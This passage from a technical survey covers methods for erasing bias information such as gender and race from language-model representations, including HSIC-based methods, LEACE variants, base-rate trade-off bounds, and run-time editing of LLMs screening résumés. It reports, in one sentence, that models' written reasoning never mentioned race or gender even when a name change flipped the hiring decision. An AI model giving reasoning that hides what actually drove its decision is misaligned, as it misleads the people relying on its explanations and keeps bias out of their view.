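For a yes-or-no bias, this is proportional to HSIC. A smaller r erases more of the bias, but also more of the other information. The table shows results for biographies encoded by frozen BERT and for DIAL tweets encoded by a DeepMoji encoder fine-tuned on sentiment. LEOPARD, applied after LEACE, kept 150 dimensions for the biographies and 15 for the tweets. Chance accuracy is 53.5% for gender and 50% for race.

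| Method | Gender | Occupation | Race | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

LEOPARD was clearly better on the biographies and worse on the tweets. It uses a projection, which can only delete whole directions, so it has to delete many of them when the encoder represents race nonlinearly. FaRM and KRaM can bend the space, but nobody has a principled way to choose their networks. Trial and error showed that four layers were enough for FaRM on the biographies and that the tweets needed seven.

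### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to produce a representation from which no later feature map can recover the bias. It edits the vectors over several rounds, each with two steps.

In the first step, it trains an encoder, a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. If Xᵢ is the encoder's input in round i and Z its output, the loss is

HSIC(Z, B) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, Y) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Xᵢ)

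B is the bias label, Y is the task label, X is the original vector, and each τ is a weight. Minimising the first term removes the bias, while the other terms reward the encoder for preserving information about the task and the original vector. Without task labels, the Y term is omitted.

The X and Xᵢ terms are useful even when task labels are available. HSIC adds up all the ways two variables are related, so training can lose a weak relation to Y with little effect on the objective. If the same information is more prominent in X, the extra terms protect it.

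The second step finds functions of Z that have zero covariance with the bias in the kernel's feature space, then selects those that covary most with Y, X and Xᵢ. This selection is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The values of the selected functions become the input for the next round. On its own, this step would have the same weakness as any linear erasure in a kernel space. Its purpose here is to make the useful information easier for the next encoder to find.

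Akbari and colleagues also tried training a single encoder without the second step. Gender and occupation accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete, even when the encoder had four hidden layers.

After every round, they trained new classifiers to predict the bias and the task. Plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage. The last few points of leakage took the longest to remove. On frozen BERT vectors without task labels, lowering gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

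They compared Obliviator with INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and an adversarial method. The table shows how far above chance a probe could still recover the bias after the best of these earlier methods.

| BERT vectors | Biographies, gender | DIAL sentiment, race | DIAL mention, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with task labels | 14 points | 13 points | 12 points |
| Frozen, without task labels | 8 points | 9 points | 12 points |

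Obliviator brought the probes close to chance in all six cases and kept more task accuracy at every level of leakage. When given task labels, it erased race from the tweets and lost little accuracy on either task. The labels made less difference for the frozen representations of biographies, perhaps because X encodes the 28 occupations more strongly than it encodes a yes-or-no task.

### Results by model, sample and fairness measure

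The trade-off also depends on the language model. On biographies, GPT-2's curves closely matched BERT's, while the small Llama model's were better. With task labels, occupation accuracy fell only mildly on DeepSeek as erasure neared completion. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate gender from occupation better, and that the accuracy lost to erasure is partly due to the model rather than a fixed link between the two. But the Llama and DeepSeek vectors are also much longer than BERT's, which may make separation easier, so these results cannot isolate the effect of capability.

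The composition of the sample had a large effect. Using DeepMoji vectors without task labels, the team varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the reverse split for sad tweets. The table compares the original vectors with vectors from which probes could recover race 55% of the time. The prediction gap is the average, across labels, of the difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts each label. The recognition gap is the root mean square of the difference in how often it correctly recognises each label.

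| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy | Prediction gap | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% → 74.5% | 0.108 → 0.024 | 0.136 → 0.091 |
| 60% | 75.6% → 69.6% | 0.227 → 0.060 | 0.241 → 0.105 |
| 70% | 74.2% → 62.8% | 0.311 → 0.065 | 0.321 → 0.092 |
| 80% | 72.4% → 57.8% | 0.375 → 0.067 | 0.382 → 0.092 |

Erasing race lowered accuracy by less than one point in the balanced sample and by almost 15 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to a biased estimate of HSIC. A simpler explanation is that race and sentiment are related in a skewed sample, so removing race also removes some information about sentiment.

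If z were completely independent of race, the prediction gap would be zero, because every prediction is a function of z. The recognition gap could remain, since z can be independent of race overall but still depend on it among happy tweets. More erasure also did not always make predictions fairer. In the 80% sample, the prediction gap rose from 0.020 to 0.067 when the probes' accuracy at recovering race fell from 65% to 55%.

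On unmodified datasets, Obliviator reduced the recognition gap for occupations from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek. On the mention task, the prediction gap fell from 0.219 to 0.006.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use HSIC only to remove the bias and preserve other information in a different way. They train an encoder e, which turns a vector x into a code z, and a decoder d, which rebuilds x from z and the bias label c. The loss is

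average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the bias label separately, so the encoder can omit it, but the encoder must store everything else about x or the reconstruction will be poor. The method uses no task labels.

Simai and colleagues prove that this objective has the right optimum. They assume that each vector is x = f(u, c), where u contains everything except the bias. They also assume that u and c are independent and that different pairs (u, c) always give different vectors. If the decoder reconstructs x perfectly and z is independent of c, then

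I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C) = H(X | C) = H(U)

The first equality holds because z is computed from x and is independent of c. The second holds because z and c together determine x, so H(X | Z, C) is zero. Since H(X | Z, C) is never negative, no other code computed from x and independent of c can retain more information. In the four-point example, c is the group and u is the sign. A point contains two bits, and the sign keeps the one that does not reveal the group.

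The theorem describes an ideal optimum, which training on a finite sample may not reach. A second result covers imperfect reconstruction, but it limits only how much of u the code loses, not how much of the bias it leaks. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for the biographies. Gender correlates with occupation, so u cannot both contain the occupation and be independent of gender.

Simai and colleagues simulated a violation of this assumption by making the bias depend increasingly on one of three coordinates of u. A probe for the bias stayed at chance throughout, but that coordinate gradually disappeared from the code. The other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

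The table compares the two methods' results on biographies at about the same gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without task labels.

| Frozen model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
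| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The advantage on BERT is 13 to 18 points, far more than the differences between probes are likely to explain. Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator themselves and reported the best of five training runs for each configuration, so the absolute figures are somewhat optimistic. Their runs only partly support the claim that Obliviator works better on more capable models. Its best result rose from 61% on BERT to 70% on DeepSeek, but its lowest fell from 56% to 50%.

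On DIAL, the autoencoder matched Obliviator with task labels in the mention task and did better in the sentiment task when leakage was low. It took about 9 minutes on the BERT biographies, compared with about 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator.

The decoder can also change the bias instead of removing it. When Simai and colleagues encoded women's biographies and decoded them with the label for men, a gender classifier trained on the original BERT vectors labelled 99.9% of the results male.

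### Giving both groups the same distribution

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) transforms each group's vectors separately until both groups have the same distribution. A classifier first predicts the group from the vector. The method then rotates the vector, finds each coordinate's percentile within the predicted group, and replaces the coordinate with the standard normal value at that percentile. On any coordinate, a woman at the 80th percentile among women and a man at the 80th percentile among men both get 0.84. Matching the distribution of each coordinate does not match the distributions of their combinations, so the method repeats the rotation and conversion, 70 times for the biographies and 150 times for the tweets.

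If the classifier is always right, both groups converge to the same normal distribution, so erasure is complete. Each group's transformation is reversible, so the only information lost is which group a representation came from. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for representations that take finitely many values with a known distribution.

If the classifier assigns a text to the wrong group, the text gets the wrong transformation, and Saillenfest shows that such errors break the guarantee. These errors should be rare for the BERT biographies, where a probe recovers gender more than 99% of the time. On DIAL, a probe recovers race only 88% of the time, so roughly one tweet in eight may get the wrong transformation.

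A gender probe scored 53.2% on the transformed biographies, which is chance. Occupation accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM. On DIAL, race accuracy was 50.2% and sentiment accuracy 71.0%, about two points below FaRM and KRaM. The recognition gap for occupations fell from 0.164 to 0.091, but KRaM reduced it further, to 0.056. Saillenfest did not compare the method with Obliviator or the autoencoder.

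### When a probe fails

None of these proofs covers a model trained on finite data, and Akbari and colleagues say that guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. The evidence that a trained model has erased a bias therefore comes from probes, which can miss a bias because they are hard to train.

Akbari and colleagues saw this happen with the single encoder with four hidden layers. Neural probes performed at chance on its output, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries, recovered the bias about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes reached similar accuracy. For their main results, they therefore trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reported the highest accuracy.

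The choice of probe may explain why KRaM looks better in some studies than in others, although the implementations also differed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* tested KRaM on biographies encoded by a frozen BERT and found that a standard neural probe predicted gender with accuracy only 3 points above chance. In Akbari and colleagues' tests on the same kind of vectors, the best earlier method left accuracy 8 points above chance.

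The results for MUtE need the same caution. Saillenfest used only standard neural probes, trained for at most 20 passes through the data. Dozens of rotations and nonlinear conversions could leave some bias in place but make it hard for such a probe to learn.

Simai and colleagues tested their autoencoder more thoroughly. On biographies, three additional types of probe recovered gender 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, while always guessing the majority gender would be correct 53.7% of the time. In the mention task, where chance is about 50%, a neural probe recovered race 52.9% of the time, but a classifier that looks up the most similar training examples reached 57.3%.

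They also tested for independence without a probe, using a permutation test that compares the HSIC between the codes and the race labels with its value after randomly shuffling the labels. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of tweets at each sample size, with a threshold that would wrongly reject independence about 5% of the time. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples for the original BERT vectors and in none for the autoencoder's codes. With 5,000 tweets, it rejected independence for the codes in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task. The codes therefore still depended on race, but the test needed thousands of tweets to detect this dependence.

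## What removal costs when the bias is entangled with the task

When Akbari and colleagues erased race from representations of tweets, accuracy fell far more when race and sentiment were closely linked than in a balanced sample. Part of such a loss is unavoidable, because a representation with no information about the bias cannot contain all the information about a label that correlates with it. The rest occurs because the methods remove more information than necessary.

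### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for the unavoidable part when the task has a yes-or-no label. Suppose a classifier has to pick out the nurses in data made up of nurses and surgeons. A group's base rate is the share of its members who really are nurses, here 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. The argument has three steps:

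1. If the representation is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it answers "nurse" equally often for women and men. Call this rate r.
2. Within a group, r can differ from the base rate only through errors. If 80% of women are nurses and the classifier answers "nurse" for 50%, it is wrong about at least 30% of women.
3. No r is close to both 0.8 and 0.2. Its distances from the two base rates add up to at least 0.6.

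The two error rates therefore satisfy

error(women) + error(men) ≥ |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6

The average group error is at least 0.3, and at least one group has an error rate of 0.3 or more.

| Rate of "nurse" answers, r | Minimum error, women | Minimum error, men | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An encoder can reach these minimums only by treating women and men differently. At r = 0.5, it has to make 30 of every 80 female nurses look like surgeons and 30 of every 80 male surgeons look like nurses.

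The bound gives both groups equal weight, so overall accuracy can be high even when a classifier is often wrong about the smaller group. If only 10% of the people are men, a classifier with r = 0.8 could be right for 94% of people and still misclassify 60% of the men.

When removal is incomplete, the bound falls by the size of the prediction gap between women and men. If the groups are equally large and the best possible adversary recovers gender 55% of the time, that gap is at most 0.1, so the errors still add up to at least 0.5.

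Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on 1994 census records. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, a gap of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
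| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

These results are consistent with the bound but barely test it, because the errors were always well above the minimum. Raising the weight to 5 closed most of the prediction gap and added less than one point to the overall error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points but hardly changed the gap, so the bound does not explain that extra error.

### Where the bound applies

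The bound applies to data with different base rates. On a balanced test set, the bound is zero, and removing a misleading clue can raise accuracy, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiment with dialect and sentiment.

Removing a rare shortcut can also barely change accuracy on the original data. Of the MultiNLI pairs with full word overlap that McCoy and colleagues counted, 89% were entailment, compared with about a third of all pairs, a base-rate gap of about 0.56. But the overlap pairs make up less than 1% of the dataset, so ignoring overlap could lower overall accuracy by as little as about 0.3 points.

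When the bias is a shortcut, making the representation independent of it in the training data may be the wrong goal. Suppose the biographies also describe people's duties, and these descriptions point to the right occupation 75% of the time for both women and men. The table gives the accuracy of two simple classifiers on three kinds of data in which the groups are the same size.

| Classifier uses | Women mostly nurses, as in training | Gender unrelated to occupation | Women mostly surgeons |
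|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Duties | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who expects the data to change would choose the second classifier. But a representation independent of gender in the training data allows at most 70% accuracy on that data, so it would have to lose some of the information about duties. The duties are a clue to gender because they point to "nurse" for 65% of women and 35% of men. In a balanced sample they are unrelated to gender, so an edit fitted on such a sample could remove gender and keep the information about duties.

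For a protected attribute, the bound depends on the choice of fairness standard. A classifier that must answer "nurse" at the same rate for both groups cannot be perfect if the proportion of nurses differs between them. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* points out that accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups, does allow a perfect classifier. So does requiring the two groups to have equal error rates within each occupation. The bound also treats the recorded labels as correct. If they reflect past discrimination, as hiring decisions may, a classifier that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

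### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures utility as the mutual information between the edited representation Z and the original X, without reference to a task. The paper assumes that X takes finitely many values, that these outnumber the groups, and that each value occurs in only one group. Perfect erasure is then always possible, and Z can retain at most H(X | B) bits of information about X, where B is the bias. Simai and colleagues' ideal autoencoder reaches the same limit. Since X determines B, the limit equals H(X) − H(B), so erasing a balanced yes-or-no attribute has to remove only one bit of information.

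A binary gender label contains at most one bit, but the task may need part of that information. If women and men are equally common in the nurse example, the occupation label contains one bit, of which gender reveals 0.28. So a representation independent of gender can contain at most the other 0.72 bits about occupation.

An edit that always gives the same vector the same output can reach the limit only if the groups' distributions match after relabelling. For example, if each group has one vector with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, the edit can give the two common vectors one output and the two rare vectors another. The paper concludes that the limit can't be reached when the distributions are unequal, but a randomised edit can still reach it. In the table, women's vectors have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and men's have 0.5 and 0.5. Each row shows how often a vector from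 that group receives each output.

| Vector | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, first | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Women, second | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Men, first | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Men, second | 0 | 30% | 20% |

Both groups get the three outputs 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so an output does not reveal gender. But someone who already knows the gender can recover the original vector exactly from the output. If the groups are equally large, the outputs preserve all 0.94 bits that the limit allows. The paper's own method often works best when it gives every group the distribution of one existing group, which would preserve at most 0.70 bits here.

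In simulations with matching distributions, the method reached the limit. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but lost far more information. The method also leaked less than the alternatives when removing gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. For these data, it had to estimate the distributions from a finite sample, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer strictly applied.

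### Probes that pick up task features

A removal method can unnecessarily destroy task information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces this damage to the probe that many methods use to locate the bias. It proves that a probe can rely on task features even when the bias features alone allow perfect accuracy.

The proof is about max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary after long training on separable data. Suppose each vector has one number for occupation, positive for nurses, and one for gender, positive for women. The table shows the effect of one round of INLP on the vectors of six people.

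| Person | Original (occupation, gender) | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could predict gender perfectly from the second number alone, with the boundary at distance 1 from the nearest people, a female nurse and a male surgeon. Their occupations fit the usual pattern for their gender, so the probe moves the boundary to a distance of 1.41 from them by giving both numbers equal weight. INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which mixes occupation with gender.

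Before the edit, a classifier that used only the sign of the first number predicted everyone's occupation correctly, regardless of gender. After the edit, the first number is zero for two people, and for the other four its sign depends only on gender, which makes the previously fair classifier unfair. A second round of INLP would reduce every vector to (0, 0).

Adversarial training can fail for a similar reason. Two encoders may both keep the adversary at chance and allow perfect task accuracy, but the one that mixes in gender can have a larger margin on the task, so training favors it.

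Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI and two sets of tweets. They trained clean classifiers only on examples with one value of the bias label, so the classifiers had no reason to use the bias. A good removal method should leave such a classifier's predictions unchanged. But with the classifier frozen, INLP reduced accuracy on MultiNLI to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between negation and contradiction. On both sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% when the task and bias labels were correlated.

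Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the bias and task labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier did not use the bias before the edit. When INLP first reduced task accuracy, after about seven rounds, changing the bias in the text moved the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

These results support Elazar and colleagues' concern that INLP, the removal method they use in amnesic probing, may also remove features that merely correlate with the target property. Their control, which removes random directions, does not rule this out because random directions do not target those features.

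To judge a finished classifier, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It compares accuracy on the examples that break the usual pattern, such as female surgeons, with a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples:

score = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

If the accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on the tweets. It raised the score when training started from a clean classifier.

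The score also avoids a problem with leakage. If the bias and task labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can recover the bias 80% of the time from a representation that contains only the task label. Leakage can therefore be high even when the classifier makes no separate use of the bias.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes has these weaknesses. Their proof does not cover LEACE, which uses covariances instead of a max-margin boundary. But LEACE can also lose task information if the representation stores the task and the bias in overlapping directions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures this overlap by erasing one property with LEACE and checking how much harder the other becomes to predict. It then trains a transformation to reduce the overlap before applying existing erasure methods. Adding this step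 raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage. Much of the usual loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from how a model arranges its information, which a developer can change.

### Protecting the task label

Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to remove the linear trace of a bias without weakening the linear trace of the task. It has to satisfy two conditions:

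Cov(z′, b) = 0 and Cov(z′, y) = Cov(z, y)

SPLINCE replaces each original vector z with an edited vector z′ that meets two conditions. The first is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the bias label b from z′ better than a constant guess would. The second keeps each coordinate's covariance with the task label y unchanged. Among linear edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the vectors least.

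For yes-or-no labels, the edit is simple to write in whitened coordinates with mean zero. Let s be the covariance of the whitened vector with b, and t its covariance with y. First remove from s whatever lies along t, then use the remainder c to measure the bias:

c = s − t(t·s)/(t·t)

z′ = z − s(c·z)/(c·c)

LEACE has the same form, with s in place of c. The SPLINCE edit reduces s to zero but leaves t unchanged, because c is at right angles to t.

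Suppose women and men are equally common, and a vector contains two numbers, one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men) and one for occupation (1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons). The two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. The table shows what each method keeps by giving the occupation number before and after each edit.

| Person | Share of people | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
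| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Male surgeon | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.625 |
| Covariance with occupation | | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

After either edit, the mean is zero for both women and men. SPLINCE restores the covariance by multiplying LEACE's number by about 1.56. This can help only a frozen or regularised head, since any other linear head can rescale its own weights. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than earlier methods on Bias in Bios and WinoBias. But on the full Bias in Bios dataset, it had no advantage once they refitted the occupation classifier.

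The second number is still positive for every nurse and negative for every surgeon, so a threshold at zero makes no errors. It also labels 80% of women and 20% of men as nurses. The base-rate bound does not apply, because linear guardedness allows the predictions to depend on gender. Protecting the covariance with occupation to preserve accuracy may therefore also preserve the gap in decisions.

Gender also remains easy to recover within each occupation, since male nurses have larger values than female nurses. He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is inevitable when the two labels correlate and a linear task signal survives. Suppose women and men had the same mean within each occupation. The overall difference between women and men would then be

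mean(women) − mean(men) = (0.8 − 0.2) × [mean(nurses) − mean(surgeons)]

Linear guardedness requires women and men to have the same mean representation. If they also have the same mean within each occupation, this is possible only if nurses and surgeons have the same mean. SPLINCE keeps the nurse and surgeon means apart, so it has to leave a difference between women and men within at least one occupation.

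TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes only the differences within each task label. In the example, it would leave the occupation number at 1 or −1, which reveals gender only as far as occupation does. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance that a linear classifier lost under LEACE. It suits a hospital that wants to share only a diagnosis, but it would not suit an employer that wants equal selection rates, because it leaves the difference in base rates unchanged.

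SPLINCE also risks preserving unidentified shortcuts, because it protects every feature that covaries with the task label. Its edits grow as the bias and the task become more alike. In whitened coordinates, the average squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of LEACE, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between s and t. The factor is 1.56 at ρ = 0.6 and about 10 at ρ = 0.95. If s and t are parallel, no edit can satisfy both conditions.

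### When erasure improves an embedding

Erasure can improve results when the unwanted property has little to do with the task. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) studied text embeddings, vectors that search engines and researchers use to find similar documents. These vectors also encode a document's language and source. In embeddings of Swiss court summaries, the direction with the most variation separated German from French almost perfectly, so a German summary was often closer to German summaries of unrelated cases than to its own French version.

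Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about language or source from document embeddings, then checked how often a document's nearest neighbour was its counterpart. The table gives the results for multilingual E5-base, one of ten models they tested.

| Documents | Property erased | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and French | Language | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | 12.4% | 74.9% |
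| Swiss cases, French and Italian | Language | 82.1% | 97.9% |
| US Supreme Court cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | 37.1% | 73.7% |
| US Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | 18.8% | 34.1% |

The base-rate bound is not an obstacle here, because the language of a summary doesn't indicate which case it describes. Search also relies on similarity scores, which count every direction, so a strong irrelevant signal can outweigh the content, whereas a trained classifier can learn to give language no weight. Across the datasets with paired documents, the improvement was larger when a single direction accounted for more of the variation (a correlation of 0.79).

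Erasure cannot add information that the model never encoded. MiniLM, a small model, found the right German or French counterpart only 0.8% of the time before erasure and 3.0% afterwards.

Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same documents they searched, which helps it remove the language signal but does not reveal which documents belong together. To check for side effects, they applied edits fitted on two of their collections to standard tests of legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Scores stayed about the same, so the edits did no visible harm and brought little benefit on other data.

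The method did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which removing information about language with LEACE gave mixed results. That study matched short queries to documents, whereas Fan and colleagues matched documents to documents. Their mathematical argument assumes that content and source are uncorrelated. If one newspaper covers mostly crime and another mostly sport, erasing the source will also remove some of the difference between those topics.

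## Editing bias out of large language models as they run

Most of the edits described so far change one finished vector per text. A chatbot that screens job applications has no single summary vector to clean, because the vector of any token at any layer can carry information about an applicant's race or gender to the final answer. Developers can edit these vectors while the model runs, without retraining it, but there are far more of them to edit, and developers know much less about what each one encodes.

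### Why one edit is not enough

A model with 40 layers computes 40,000 vectors for a résumé of 1,000 tokens. The applicant's name appears near the top, but information about it spreads to the vectors of later tokens.

Fitting LEACE requires a label for each vector. For part of speech, the experiments in *LEACE* used an automatic tagger to label every word. No comparable tool marks the words from which a model infers race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, cite this lack of token-level labels as one reason older erasure methods are hard to apply to chatbots.

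Later layers can also undo an edit, as Elazar and colleagues found in BERT. Each layer i adds its output c to a running total x, which researchers call the residual stream:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

An edit to xᵢ therefore changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may compensate for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a word's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the first component's output also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

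Such corrections also occur when nobody edits the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, the average cosine similarity between these contributions was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed the previous one's contribution. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest that this is why steering a model often takes very large edits. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

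### Moving a projection to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edit every token at every layer with affine concept editing, a method from Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. At each layer, they compute the average vectors μ₁ and μ₀ of two groups, such as texts about Black and White people. They divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation σ and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. The target b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on u:

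b = ½(μ₁·u + μ₀·u)

The edit then moves each vector v along u until its projection equals b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The table compares this edit with two alternatives, using invented projections. The group averages are 12 and 8, so the midpoint is 10.

| Group | Original projection | Add −2 | Set to zero | Move to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
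| 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Adding a steering vector moves both groups by the same amount, so the gap between them remains 4. It may still shift decisions towards one group, but a developer has to know which group to shift them towards. Setting the projection to zero closes the gap, but it moves every vector at least 7 units, possibly to values that the model has never processed. The midpoint edit also closes the gap, and it moves each vector at most 3 units.

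Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is not a neutral value, because typical vectors lie far from the origin. In one recurrent model, zeroing a direction produced gibberish, while an edit relative to a group average produced coherent text. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that zeroing the direction between the group means is equivalent to LEACE when the vectors have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Vectors inside a language model rarely meet these conditions. LEACE does not need them, because it changes only a vector's deviation from the average.

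The version that Karvonen and Marks use can leave part of the difference between the group means in place, because dividing by the standard deviations can turn u away from that difference. For example, if the difference is (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, then u points along (1, 1) and a difference of (0.5, −0.5) remains, which a linear probe could still use. Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from affecting decisions and did not aim to erase every trace of them.

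### Hiring decisions under realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the signs of race and gender, such as names and pronouns. They included one of four instructions against bias in each prompt and averaged the results across the four.

With simple prompts, the race gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. Adding a description of Meta's locations and culture from its careers page raised the gap from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the realistic prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text made little difference.

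Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap under the Meta prompt, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name reversed the decision, so an employer reading it would not have noticed the bias.

The direction of the bias varies across models and prompts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the race gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and then to no detectable gap in 2026. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, inclusive wording in job postings favoured non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit disadvantaged them. A midpoint edit is suitable here because it does not require knowing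 which group a model favours. Instructions are less dependable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese résumés and found that all of them favoured women even when told to disregard names and gender.

Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then applied the edit to the four open models as they processed real résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. They could not edit the commercial models, because editing requires access to a model's internal vectors.

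The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or predominantly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap. The gap alone does not prove that the models inferred race, because colleges also differ in prestige and other ways. The edit used a race direction computed from other texts, so its success in reducing the gap is better evidence that they did.

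The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

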